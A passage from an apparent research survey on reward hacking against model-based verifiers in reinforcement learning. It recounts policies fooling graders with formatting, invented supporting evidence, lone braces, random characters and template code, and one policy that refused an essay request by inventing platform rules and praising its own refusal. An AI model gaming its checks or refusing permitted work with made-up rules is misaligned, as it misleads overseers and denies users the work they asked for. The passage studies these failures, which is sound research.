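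The accepted responses did look different. On HotpotQA, 59% of the policy's responses had Markdown headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. The policy's responses were also longer and used more bold text and bullet points. To test whether appearance alone could change the grade, Su asked GPT-4o to add structure to existing responses without changing their answers, then had GPT-4o grade them again. Su repeated the test with a second model, labelled "GPT-5 (o3)", as the rewriter. The table gives the share of responses that GPT-4o marked correct.

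| Model that wrote the responses | Test | Original | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, 45% HotpotQA | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, 45% HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
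| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

The normal models' responses gained 7 to 17 points, while the exploiting model's responses lost points in three of four tests. Su concludes that the exploiting model's high scores came entirely from formatting.

The results support a weaker conclusion. Structure seems to influence GPT-4o's grades, but when GPT-4o did the rewriting, the exploiting model's SimpleQA responses gained 10 points, about as much as the others. Rewriting also never brought a normal model above 22% on SimpleQA, well short of 31.3%. An invented "Key context" section gives the grader false evidence for the answer, so it is more than formatting. The rewriting models may also have improved some answers. Su doesn't report repeating the string match on the rewritten responses, which would have helped rule this out.

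Su doesn't explain why the other 15 runs stayed normal. Four trained only on mathematics and never used the question-answering reward. In eight others, HotpotQA made up 40% or 45% of the data, so the policy had fewer than half as many chances per step to find the exploit. If the number of steps needed to find it is inversely proportional to HotpotQA's share of the data, an exploit that appeared at step 400 on HotpotQA alone would appear at roughly step 900 to 1,000 on these mixes, possibly after the runs ended. The remaining three trained other base models on HotpotQA alone. Those models may have produced the rewarded style less often at the start, or chance may have delayed the exploit.

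Su later replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one for judging whether the predicted answer means the same as the reference. The new grader also runs at temperature 0 instead of 0.5, which removes most of the randomness from its output. Su has seen no reward hacking in many later runs, but this is weak evidence that the new grader is safer, because only one of the 12 runs with the old question-answering reward went wrong. At that rate, another 12 runs with the old grader would all stay normal about 35% of the time. Su also uses the new grader for both training and evaluation, so a gradual exploit could look like progress.

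### Code in place of an answer

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026) presents 1,120 tasks that a language model performs on a simulated phone with email, messages, a calendar and other apps. The verifier checks every action that changes something against a human-written list of correct actions. A program checks details that must match exactly, such as which email the policy answered, and a language model checks free text. Unlike a hybrid verifier, this verifier accepts an action only if it passes every applicable check.

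This strictness offers little protection in the search tasks, where the policy looks something up and sends the user the answer in one message. That message is the only action the verifier examines, so the verdict depends almost entirely on the language model. When the team at Meta used an early version of the verifier as a reward, the policy learned to exploit it in these tasks by putting increasingly complex code into its messages, which the language model accepted.

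In one task, the policy had to find the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. It announced a result and wrote a heading for the most common contact, but put a long string of nested template conditions where the name should have been. The verifier passed the message even though it named no one.

The team added a check on the message's style, using the same check for every task, and reports that this prevented further exploitation. *ARE* (2025), a paper on the software behind the benchmark, had already described the exploit and the fix. Neither account gives a training curve, says when the exploit began or reports the share of messages affected, so it is unclear whether the policy collapsed or used the exploit only occasionally, and how much further training the repaired verifier withstood.

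Froger and colleagues also compared the verifier's verdicts with human labels on 450 recorded attempts by various models and found a precision of 0.99. But the attempts came from ordinary runs of the benchmark, so that figure is little evidence of how reliable the verifier is when a policy trains against it. The team also altered correct sequences of actions to see whether the verdict changed when it should. They acknowledge that such tests "only catch anticipated behaviors".

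Fixing one exploit can also lead to another. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to imitate people in conversation, with the small Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the judge. The models learned to write overlong replies, repeat recent turns word for word and offer several alternative replies in parentheses. Better filters and a length-based reward stopped some of the simpler exploits, but new ones appeared. All the exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't used in training because of its cost and rate limits. These results are weaker evidence about answer checking, because judging whether a reply sounds human leaves far more room for interpretation than comparing an answer with a reference.

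### What laboratories report about their own verifiers

In *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), the Chinese company ByteDance describes two model-based verifiers for problems with known answers. Seed-Verifier follows written principles and returns YES or NO. Seed-Thinking-Verifier reasons in detail before giving its verdict, and ByteDance trained it to check answers alongside other mathematical reasoning tasks.

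ByteDance lists reward hacking as one of the plain verifier's problems. It writes that non-thinking models "may exploit loopholes" and argues that detailed reasoning makes loopholes harder to exploit. It also says the plain verifier gives inconsistent verdicts on equivalent answers, such as 2¹⁹ and 524288, and mishandles some unusual cases.

The supporting evidence is accuracy on 456 hand-labelled examples, where the plain verifier was right 82.7% of the time and the reasoning verifier 99.3%. ByteDance chose these examples because the plain verifier handled them unreliably, so they exaggerate the difference on ordinary answers. On the training examples, both verifiers exceeded 98%. ByteDance doesn't describe an exploited run, give an example of a loophole or estimate how often exploitation occurred. In describing the training data, ByteDance also names Seed-Verifier as the checker for science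 and mathematics problems, so it is unclear how far the reasoning verifier had replaced it.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), from another Chinese company, MiniMax, describes a generative verifier for science questions whose answers can take many forms. MiniMax found that its generative reward models gave higher scores to longer responses whether or not the reasoning was better. Before training, it tried to fix this with more varied examples, adversarial examples and changes to the model's architecture. These measures "frequently failed" once reinforcement learning began. MiniMax therefore monitored response length during training and recalibrated the reward model whenever responses grew longer without better results.

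MiniMax gives no curves or rates for these episodes. It also used generative reward models for tasks such as creative writing, and doesn't say whether the preference for length caused problems when the model was checking answers against a reference. Still, its experience suggests that a verifier that passes tests before training can fail during it. Responses grew longer at MiniMax and in Su's run but shrank to almost nothing in the run by Zhao and colleagues, so monitoring only for long responses would have missed that collapse.

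In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI reports reward hacking against its helpfulness reward model, along with worse performance on complex reasoning tasks. That reward model scored helpfulness and did not verify answers, so the case shows that exploiting one reward can damage a skill the reward doesn't measure. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, examines rewards for coding agents and finds that targeted verifier design suppresses reward hacking, but that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy improves.

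### How often it happens

These cases show that a policy can exploit a model-based verifier without anyone planting a flaw, but they don't show how often this happens. Only Su gives enough information to calculate a rate, one of the 12 runs that used the question-answering reward. The 95% confidence interval is 0.2% to 38%, and even that assumes the 12 runs were repeats of one experiment, although each used a different combination of model and data.

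Published cases are also a biased sample. People have little reason to write about a run in which the verifier worked, so collapses are probably overrepresented. Runs without a collapse appear mainly in planned comparisons such as *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), which found a language-model judge harmless in its setting. But a company may not disclose an embarrassing failure, and a team that never reads its model's responses may not notice an exploit. Conspicuous exploits are therefore more likely to be published than ones that raise a score by a few points.

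Individual cases also show little about why one verifier fails and another doesn't. Zhao and colleagues traced the false rewards to their verifier but didn't establish whether its size, its prompt or the policy's behavior made the collapse possible. Su changed the grader's prompt and sampling settings together, so it's unclear which change, if either, prevented later exploits. Separating these explanations requires runs that vary one factor at a time.

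## Controlled comparisons of verifiers under the same training

Huang and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison by training the same policy several times with the same settings but different verifiers. The first version of their study, *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (2025), used one mathematics dataset for training. A later version added two datasets and a run with a discriminative verifier.

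The policy was the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which is not trained to follow instructions. Training used GRPO with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. One run used only Math-Verify, Hugging Face's rule-based verifier, and the others used hybrids that applied Math-Verify first and then a language model. The table shows each language model's accuracy on answers that Math-Verify had rejected, averaged over four mathematics datasets.

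| Language model in the hybrid | Output | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, untuned | Reasoning, then verdict | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Reasoning, then verdict | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| general-verifier (1.5B) | Reasoning, then verdict | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | Verdict only | 0.90 | 0.78 |

Huang and colleagues made R1-Distill-Verifier themselves by fine-tuning the small untuned model, which tended to overthink. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model answered 1,000 problems eight times each, and GPT-4o marked the answers. The small model then wrote its own judgments of the same answers. Huang and colleagues discarded duplicate judgments and any that disagreed with GPT-4o's, then trained the small model on the roughly 20,000 that remained.

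The experiments tracked the training reward, an oracle reward from GPT-4o, and held-out accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, from grade-school problems to competitions. A rule-based checker scored the benchmarks, so writing lone braces, which could fool the verifier in training, could not raise benchmark accuracy.

### A collapse that the results table hides

| Verifier | DeepScaleR: six benchmarks | Skywork-OR1: six benchmarks | WebInstruct-Verified: GPQA-Diamond |
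|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules + untuned 1.5B model | 57.3 | not run | not run |
| Rules + general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules + R1-Distill-Verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| *Step at which R1-Distill-Verifier's reward left the oracle's* | *about 450* | *400* | *about 200* |

On DeepScaleR, the run with R1-Distill-Verifier appeared to train normally for about 450 steps. The training reward then rose sharply while the oracle reward did not, and held-out accuracy collapsed. In the other runs, the two rewards stayed close together.

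The score of 55.6 doesn't show any of this because the mathematics results come from each run's best checkpoint. The exploited verifier therefore looks slightly better than the rules in the averages. A trainer who kept testing on held-out problems could have stopped early and saved that checkpoint, but would have gained almost nothing from adding the language model.

The first version of the study reported an even higher score for the exploited run. Its best checkpoint averaged 58.1, against 55.1 for the rules and 58.3 for the untuned hybrid. Much of the apparent gain came from AMC 2023, a competition set of only 40 problems, where the policy answered each problem once and got 31 right. When Huang and colleagues averaged over 32 attempts per AMC problem, the run's six-benchmark average fell by 2.5 points. If the other five scores stayed the same, the AMC score fell by about 15 points.

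The gains from the healthy hybrids also depend partly on how the benchmarks are graded. In the first version, GPT-4o graded the benchmark answers as a check on the rule-based grading. On the five benchmarks other than AMC 2023, the untuned hybrid leads the rule-based verifier by 2.4 points with rule-based grading but by only 0.9 with GPT-4o. On Minerva Math, a set of university-level science problems, the hybrid leads by 41.2 to 37.5 with rule-based grading but trails by 50.0 to 53.3 with GPT-4o. The exploited run's best checkpoint falls 1.2 points below the rule-based verifier on the same five benchmarks.

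A small gain on this dataset is also plausible because many DeepScaleR answers are plain numbers from competitions, which rule-based verifiers handle well. Aggarwal and colleagues also trained policies with both kinds of verifier, and found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check.

### A brace that became a set

Huang and colleagues found that most of the wrong answers R1-Distill-Verifier accepted were either a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of random characters. Two published transcripts show how it came to accept such answers.

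In one example, the problem was to add 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, and the reference answer was 0.3. The policy's answer was only an opening brace. The verifier's reasoning described this as "a set containing a single element, which is 0.3". The 0.3 came from the reference answer, since the policy had written no number. The verifier then treated a set with one element as equivalent to that element and gave the reward.

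The other problem involved a functional equation and had a reference answer of 2039191. The policy output a few lines of random-looking characters. The verifier began a sentence about whether the extracted answer matched, copied the characters into it, and ended its reasoning mid-sentence. It then judged the two answers mathematically equivalent.

The verifier failed differently in the two cases. With the brace, it reasoned but treated the reference answer as part of the policy's response, while with the noise it gave a verdict without making any comparison. Neither exploit depends on the question, so a policy that learns one on hard problems can use it on nearly any other problem.

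### The same verifier on two more datasets

Huang and colleagues trained for 700 steps on Skywork-OR1, a harder mathematics collection, and the rewards diverged at step 400. This time the best checkpoint was clearly worse than with the rules, by 3.2 points on average, and it was lower on all six benchmarks. Wrong answers that the verifier accepted may have been harming training before the curves visibly separated. Or learning may have been normal until step 400, and the run missed the improvement that the others made afterwards. Comparing the runs at the same step would distinguish these explanations, but the table compares only their best results.

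On WebInstruct-Verified, where rule-based verification misses more than half of the correct answers, the reward from R1-Distill-Verifier diverged from that of the oracle, GPT-4o, after about 200 steps. The gap grew to roughly 0.2, meaning that the verifier's acceptance rate was about 20 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult multiple-choice science questions, stagnated and then declined.

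The final comparison uses GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 questions. The scores correspond to 72 correct answers before training and 71 after training with R1-Distill-Verifier, so that run had no measurable effect. Training with the rules alone raised the number to 82, and training with general-verifier raised it to 89. Huang and colleagues attribute the seven-question difference between those two runs to correct answers that the rules reject. Their explanation is reasonable, but seven questions are weak evidence for it.

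Exploitation began earliest on the dataset where the rule-based verifier misses the most correct answers. A possible reason, based on the growth equations, is that an accepted exploit gets a larger advantage when the other responses in its group fail. Varied questions with answers that are hard to match would produce more such groups. However, with only one run per dataset, the order could be due to chance.

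### More accurate, and easier to exploit

Fine-tuning had raised R1-Distill-Verifier's precision and recall on ordinary answers, and Huang and colleagues expected it to provide a better training signal. Instead, training with it produced the only collapses in the study. They conclude that a verifier's classification accuracy does not reliably predict how robust it will be during training.

The accuracy figures hint at the problem, since they show that fine-tuning mainly made the model accept answers more often. Suppose the rules have rejected 100 correct DeepScaleR answers, along with many wrong ones. At the measured precision and recall, the untuned model would accept 50 of the correct answers and about 21 wrong ones, while R1-Distill-Verifier would accept 58 correct answers and about 26 wrong ones. Averaged over all four datasets, R1-Distill-Verifier's precision was higher than the untuned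 model's, but only because it accepted more correct answers while accepting about as many wrong ones.

The answers used for fine-tuning, like those in the test, came from a strong model's serious attempts, so they probably included few lone braces. The fine-tuning could therefore improve the verifier's judgment of answers like 45° and π/4 without teaching it how to respond to a brace. It also aimed to shorten the verifier's reasoning, which may have removed some useful checking along with the overthinking. The unfinished sentence about the keyboard noise is consistent with this explanation, but Huang and colleagues didn't test it.

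It is less certain that fine-tuning *caused* the vulnerability, because the two versions of the model also received different prompts. The untuned model received only the reference answer and the policy's answer, with instructions to reject an answer that was "nonsensical (e.g., a random string)". The prompt for the fine-tuned verifiers added the question and omitted that instruction. In the published transcripts, R1-Distill-Verifier accepts the brace and the noise under this second prompt.

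Both changes could plausibly have made R1-Distill-Verifier easier to fool. Zhao and colleagues eliminated nearly all of their large verifier's false positives on mathematics by removing the question, and a warning about random strings could help against a policy that writes them. Running the untuned model with the second prompt, or R1-Distill-Verifier with the first, would have separated the effects of the prompt and the fine-tuning. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues describe using the version with the question for all the fine-tuned verifiers, and general-verifier was not exploited.

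The study also appears to contain only one run of each configuration, which is another reason for caution, though an understandable limitation because each run used 32 H100 processors for about three days. R1-Distill-Verifier failed on all three datasets, while general-verifier and the rules failed on none, and this pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the claim about fine-tuning depends on the untuned model, and Huang and colleagues trained against that model only once.

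The untuned model may also have been nearly as exploitable as R1-Distill-Verifier, and its single run may have stayed healthy only because it ended before a collapse began. In the paper's separate test with planted junk answers, the untuned model accepted lone symbols 24% of the time and R1-Distill-Verifier 30%. If the step at which collapse begins is inversely proportional to the false-positive rate, that difference would delay a collapse from step 450 to only about step 560.

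Static accuracy also failed to predict how well policies would perform when trained with the verifiers that weren't exploited. General-verifier was far more accurate than the untuned model on rejected answers, yet the policies trained with the two verifiers finished within 0.3 points of each other on DeepScaleR. Static accuracy still matters, since a verifier that misses most correct answers can't provide much training signal, but it only measures performance on the kind of answers policies write before they learn to exploit the verifier.

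### A discriminative verifier that held

Huang and colleagues then trained on DeepScaleR with xVerify-3B-Ia as the language model in the hybrid.

| Step | 50 | 250 | 300 | 350 | 400 | 450 | 550 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.433 | 0.508 | 0.523 | 0.534 | 0.555 | 0.524 | 0.556 |
| Oracle reward | 0.432 | 0.505 | 0.520 | 0.530 | 0.552 | 0.523 | 0.553 |
| AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | 6.9 | 15.2 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 16.2 | 19.3 | 21.7 |

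The gap between the rewards never exceeded 0.004, or four responses in a thousand, and it did not grow. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, dipped between steps 300 and 400 but reached its highest value, 21.7%, at the end. This is slightly above the 20.4% from the best other DeepScaleR run. Huang and colleagues don't report results on the other five benchmarks for this run.

A small gap between the two average rewards can hide errors, because wrong answers that xVerify accepts can cancel out correct ones that it rejects. The oracle also appears to combine GPT-4o with the rules, and if so, any answer the rules accept counts equally towards both rewards. The rising AIME score is stronger evidence because it depends on neither xVerify nor GPT-4o. However, the run lasted only about 100 steps beyond the point where R1-Distill-Verifier failed, which is too short to rule out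 a rarer exploit.

Huang and colleagues argue that xVerify resists because it writes no reasoning that an answer could disrupt. A generative verifier bases its verdict on the text it has just written, and the policy's answer can influence that text. An answer such as "The answer is correct. I verified this by checking step by step" can lead the verifier to agree with it. The keyboard noise apparently cut the verifier's reasoning short.

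The transcripts support this explanation of how R1-Distill-Verifier failed. They don't show that leaving out the reasoning protected xVerify, because the two verifiers differ in almost every other way. The details of xVerify come from the paper that introduced it, *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025).

| | R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | xVerify-3B-Ia |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
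| Training examples | About 20,000 | 43,204 |
| Source of the answers it learned from | One 32B reasoning model on one mathematics dataset | 15 models on 17 datasets, including multiple choice, short answers and classification |
| Labels | GPT-4o | Two rounds of GPT-4o, with human checks of hard mathematics and disagreements |
| Choice of words when judging | Random sampling at temperature 0.6 | Most probable word each time |

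(Huang and colleagues put xVerify's training data at about 190,000 examples, but that is the size of the pool from which Chen and colleagues selected.)

The training data may matter most. Chen and colleagues collected answers from some weak models, including one with 1.5 billion parameters, and kept some extremely long responses. They told annotators to mark a response incorrect if it never settled on an answer, or if it was irrelevant but happened to contain the right answer. So xVerify was probably trained on plenty of bad output labeled incorrect, while R1-Distill-Verifier was trained on a capable model's serious attempts.

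Size is a less likely explanation, because even the smallest xVerify, with 0.5 billion parameters, rejected almost all of the planted junk in Huang and colleagues' separate test. It shares its training data and output format with the 3-billion-parameter version, so this result doesn't separate the effects of data and format. A stronger verifier can still help. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewards from the small GPT-4o-mini rose well beyond those of a panel of reference models, while rewards from the much larger GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to the panel's.

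General-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning, showed no sign of exploitation on three datasets. It is the study's best evidence that a verifier can write out its reasoning without being exploited, at least over several hundred training steps.

### The same comparison with matched judges

A fairer test would train both kinds of verifier from the same starting model on the same labels. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, although their judges scored the quality of general responses from 0 to 9 without reference answers.

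Liu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold-standard judge. They used its scores as labels to train smaller judges, all built from Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Some judges learned to output a score directly, while others learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and were then trained further with reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues trained three policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, then used the gold judge to score the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out requests.

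The result was the opposite of what we would expect from Huang and colleagues' explanation. Training against judges that output a score directly always ended in severe reward hacking, whether the judge had 1.7 billion parameters or 14 billion. Larger judges delayed the hacking and allowed a higher peak in the gold score, but they didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The gold score kept rising with the reasoning judges, which agrees with ByteDance's view that detailed reasoning makes a verifier harder to exploit.

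The most successful policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse requests. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it claimed that the platform's rules forbade writing essays, made up the text of those rules, and added a favourable assessment of its own refusal. Liu and colleagues found this strategy in all 100 responses they inspected. The gold judge gave such responses high scores, even after the researchers repeatedly changed its prompt to counter this pattern. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1. On a public creative-writing benchmark that GPT-4.1 judged, the policy scored 89.6%, above several leading models of the time.

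Training with the reasoning judges had led the policy to an exploit that also worked on the gold judge, so the curve meant to reveal exploitation showed success instead. These judges had been trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, which may have contributed to the result. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, the policies learned to fool those judges but not the gold judge.

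Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses was again a poor predictor of whether training would succeed. A 14-billion-parameter judge that received scoring guidelines and output its score directly had an agreement of 89.7, where 100 is perfect, while a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had 85.9. Training failed with the 14-billion-parameter judge and succeeded with the smaller one, according to the gold judge's scores.

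Judges that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning before scoring led to worse hacking than judges that wrote about 200, and judges that wrote nearly 1,000 led to the highest gold scores. This somewhat supports the suspicion that training R1-Distill-Verifier to be concise did harm.

These findings don't transfer directly to answer checking. An invented policy can influence a judge of general helpfulness when it decides whether a refusal is appropriate, but a verifier checking an answer such as π/4 doesn't have to make that decision. The experiment does show that outputting a verdict directly isn't enough to make a judge robust, so xVerify's resistance probably comes partly from its training data or the narrowness of its task. The obvious next experiment would be to train a generative verifier on xVerify's data.

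The shared exploit is also relevant to Huang and colleagues' study, which used GPT-4o both to label training data for R1-Distill-Verifier and xVerify and to judge whether policies were exploiting them. The study checked GPT-4o against human annotators on ordinary answers, but Su's run had shown that a policy can learn to fool GPT-4o. This hardly matters where the verifier's reward diverged from GPT-4o's, because any junk that GPT-4o accepted would mean the true gap was even larger. But if the two rewards stayed close, the comparison would miss an exploit that fooled both models. For xVerify, the evidence against such an exploit is that the policy's AIME score, graded by a rule-based checker, was still rising when the run ended.

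## What the training curves show when a trusted scorer watches

Policies can learn to fool GPT-4o, which Huang and colleagues used as their trusted scorer, so other studies have looked for a better standard. One used an unusual task where a program can compute the exact reward. Others compared the training verifier with stronger language models, which allows more realistic tasks but leaves some doubt about the scores.

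### An exact score for every response

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, an AI agent requests a tool call, such as sending an email, and a list of access rules allows or blocks it. The rules depend on ten features, such as the user's role and whether the message contains personal data. The policy is given the request, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision. The features combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can check every combination to work out which features determined the decision.

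A set of features is *sufficient* if their values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. The exact reward combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of cited features that mattered, and recall is the share of a smallest sufficient set that the explanation covers. The reward also includes penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against seven kinds of flawed verifier. Each run lasted 150 steps with eight responses per step, and the exact program scored every response without influencing training. The table gives the model's exact score on 96 held-out cases. Before training, this score was 0.731.

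| Verifier used in training | Exact score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact program | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Measures recall but not precision | 0.692 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |
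| Lacks one access rule | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Uses a language model to find the cited features | 0.865 |

Policies exploited the sufficiency and recall verifiers by padding their explanations with irrelevant features. Citing all ten features is always sufficient, so a verifier that checks only sufficiency never penalises the padding. Late in one run, an explanation cited eight features, of which only three mattered. The training verifier scored it 1.00, and the exact program scored it 0.55. By the end of that run, the training verifier's average score on the held-out cases was 0.940, while the exact score had fallen to 0.667.

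The verifier that checked only the stated decision stopped providing a training signal almost immediately. The prompt contains the decision, so nearly every response stated it correctly and earned the full reward. In 137 of the 150 steps, all eight responses earned the same reward, so the policy learned nothing.

Random misreadings weakened the training signal. The policy still improved when the verifier misread each of ten features 5% of the time, which means at least one error on about 40% of responses. At a 15% misreading rate, which means at least one error on about 80% of responses, the policy ended below its starting point.

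The remaining flaws had little effect on learning. The verifier that lacked an access rule scored the trained policies 0.31 to 0.38 too low, but those policies learned about as much as policies trained with the exact reward. Training compared responses within a group, as GRPO does, so an error that lowers every score by the same amount cancels out.

### Why the language-model judge did no harm

The study calls a verifier *optimistic* if it scores a standard set of test explanations too high on average. Optimism is dangerous when the verifier gives too high a score to a kind of response that the policy can learn to write, such as a padded explanation. A pessimistic verifier scores good responses too low, which wastes some of the training signal but doesn't teach the policy a particular exploit.

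By this measure the language-model judge, Claude Haiku, was slightly pessimistic. Given two test explanations of different quality, it ranked the worse one higher 9% of the time, compared with 21% for the sufficiency check. But it overrated the policy's own explanations at the start of training, giving them 0.884 when the exact score was 0.731, which is why the researchers had informally expected exploitation. So whether a verifier is optimistic depends on which responses it scores.

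The judge's narrow task may matter more. Haiku only listed the features that an explanation cited, and a program then computed precision and recall, so padding still lowered the reward. To exploit Haiku, the policy would have had to mislead it about what the explanation mentioned, which is harder than misleading a judge about whether an answer is correct.

Also, only one run used this judge, and it sampled 1,200 responses in total. An exploit that the policy writes once in 10,000 responses would probably not have appeared.

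The researchers repeated much of the experiment with a second implementation and another model family. All ten new runs with the sufficiency check ended below their controls, seven of them by more than two standard errors. The shortfall ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, against about 0.22 in the original runs. Changing the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision or the amount of training didn't explain the difference. The tendency to pad therefore looks robust, but the amount of damage it does seems to vary between setups.

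### Scoring by rubric

Many questions in medicine and science have no single correct answer to check a response against. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examines training in which the verifier uses a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for each question. The verifier marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weight of the criteria marked as met divided by the total weight. If the verifier marks six of ten equally weighted criteria as met, the reward is 0.6.

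Grading with a rubric takes many decisions about a long text, whereas checking π/4 against a reference answer takes one decision about a short string. Each rubric decision offers partial credit that the policy can gain by fooling the verifier. The rubric can also be incomplete, so a policy can earn more by writing a worse response even if the verifier makes no mistakes. The two methods overlap when people write rubrics from reference answers. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained on such rubrics scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, against 32.0 for policies trained on rubrics written without reference answers.

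The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 used the same rubrics to score responses to 300 held-out questions.

The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. Newly credited criteria are those that the training verifier has started to credit since the previous checkpoint. If GPT-4o-mini newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%. Criteria that divide the panel don't count as exploited, so the measure is conservative.

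With GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, without an upward trend.

The rate can rise even if the policy isn't gaining false credits any faster. Suppose the policy gains 61 genuine credits and 39 false ones between two checkpoints, a rate of 39%. If it later gains 21 genuine credits and 39 false ones, the rate rises to 65% because real learning has slowed.

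HealthBench provides better evidence that quality declined. Physicians wrote its criteria, and GPT-4.1 graded the responses. With GPT-4o-mini as the training verifier, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper reports that this run lost 25% of its gain, but its table gives about 19%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. The panel's score for the GPT-4o-mini run also rose, from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450.

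The false credits were ordinary grading mistakes. In 36% of 53,447 cases, the verifier credited a criterion when the response met only part of it, such as naming two symptoms when the criterion required three. In another 35%, it credited something the response didn't state. In the rest, it accepted a loose match, such as a related concept. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

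The panel is not clearly more accurate than GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger verifier. On criteria labelled by medical and science experts, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on an accuracy measure that weights passes and failures equally. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The close agreement between GPT-OSS-120B and the panel during training could therefore include shared mistakes.

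An accurate verifier wouldn't have fixed incomplete rubrics either. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% without them. The trained policy covered more points but wrote nearly three times as much and made more factual errors. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and only about 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content.

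### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running a panel of frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a cheaper measure, the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the policy and the rubrics.

At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten responses to every test question with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then compute how probable the same policy finds those responses with and without the rubric. The gap is

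average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the averages are −1.2 and −0.9, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to respond without seeing the rubric the way it would if it could see it.

The policy answers well when it can see the rubric. In medicine, the panel gave its responses with the rubric 0.75 before training and between 0.79 and 0.83 afterwards. Without the rubric, the run with GPT-4o-mini never scored above 0.38. The responses written with the rubric are therefore a stable target, and a policy that learns to fool GPT-4o-mini instead of meeting the criteria stops getting closer to that target.

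In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, whereas the training reward always peaked at or next to the last checkpoint. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, stopping at the gap's peak left the panel reward at most about 0.1 percentage points below its best value, compared with 0.5 to 1.8 points when stopping at the training reward's peak. The practical benefit was therefore modest.

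The method doesn't transfer directly to checking reference answers. A policy that sees the reference answer in its prompt, such as π/4, can copy it without solving the problem, so its responses may not show what good reasoning looks like.

### Biases planted in a judge

GPT-4o-mini's flaws arose naturally, so it is hard to tell when the policy found any particular one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted known biases instead. One judge scored each response against a rubric. Another checked for a particular feature, such as self-praise, and added 0.5 to the reward if it was present. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy was Qwen3-4B. The average bonus directly measures how much of the reward comes from the planted bias.

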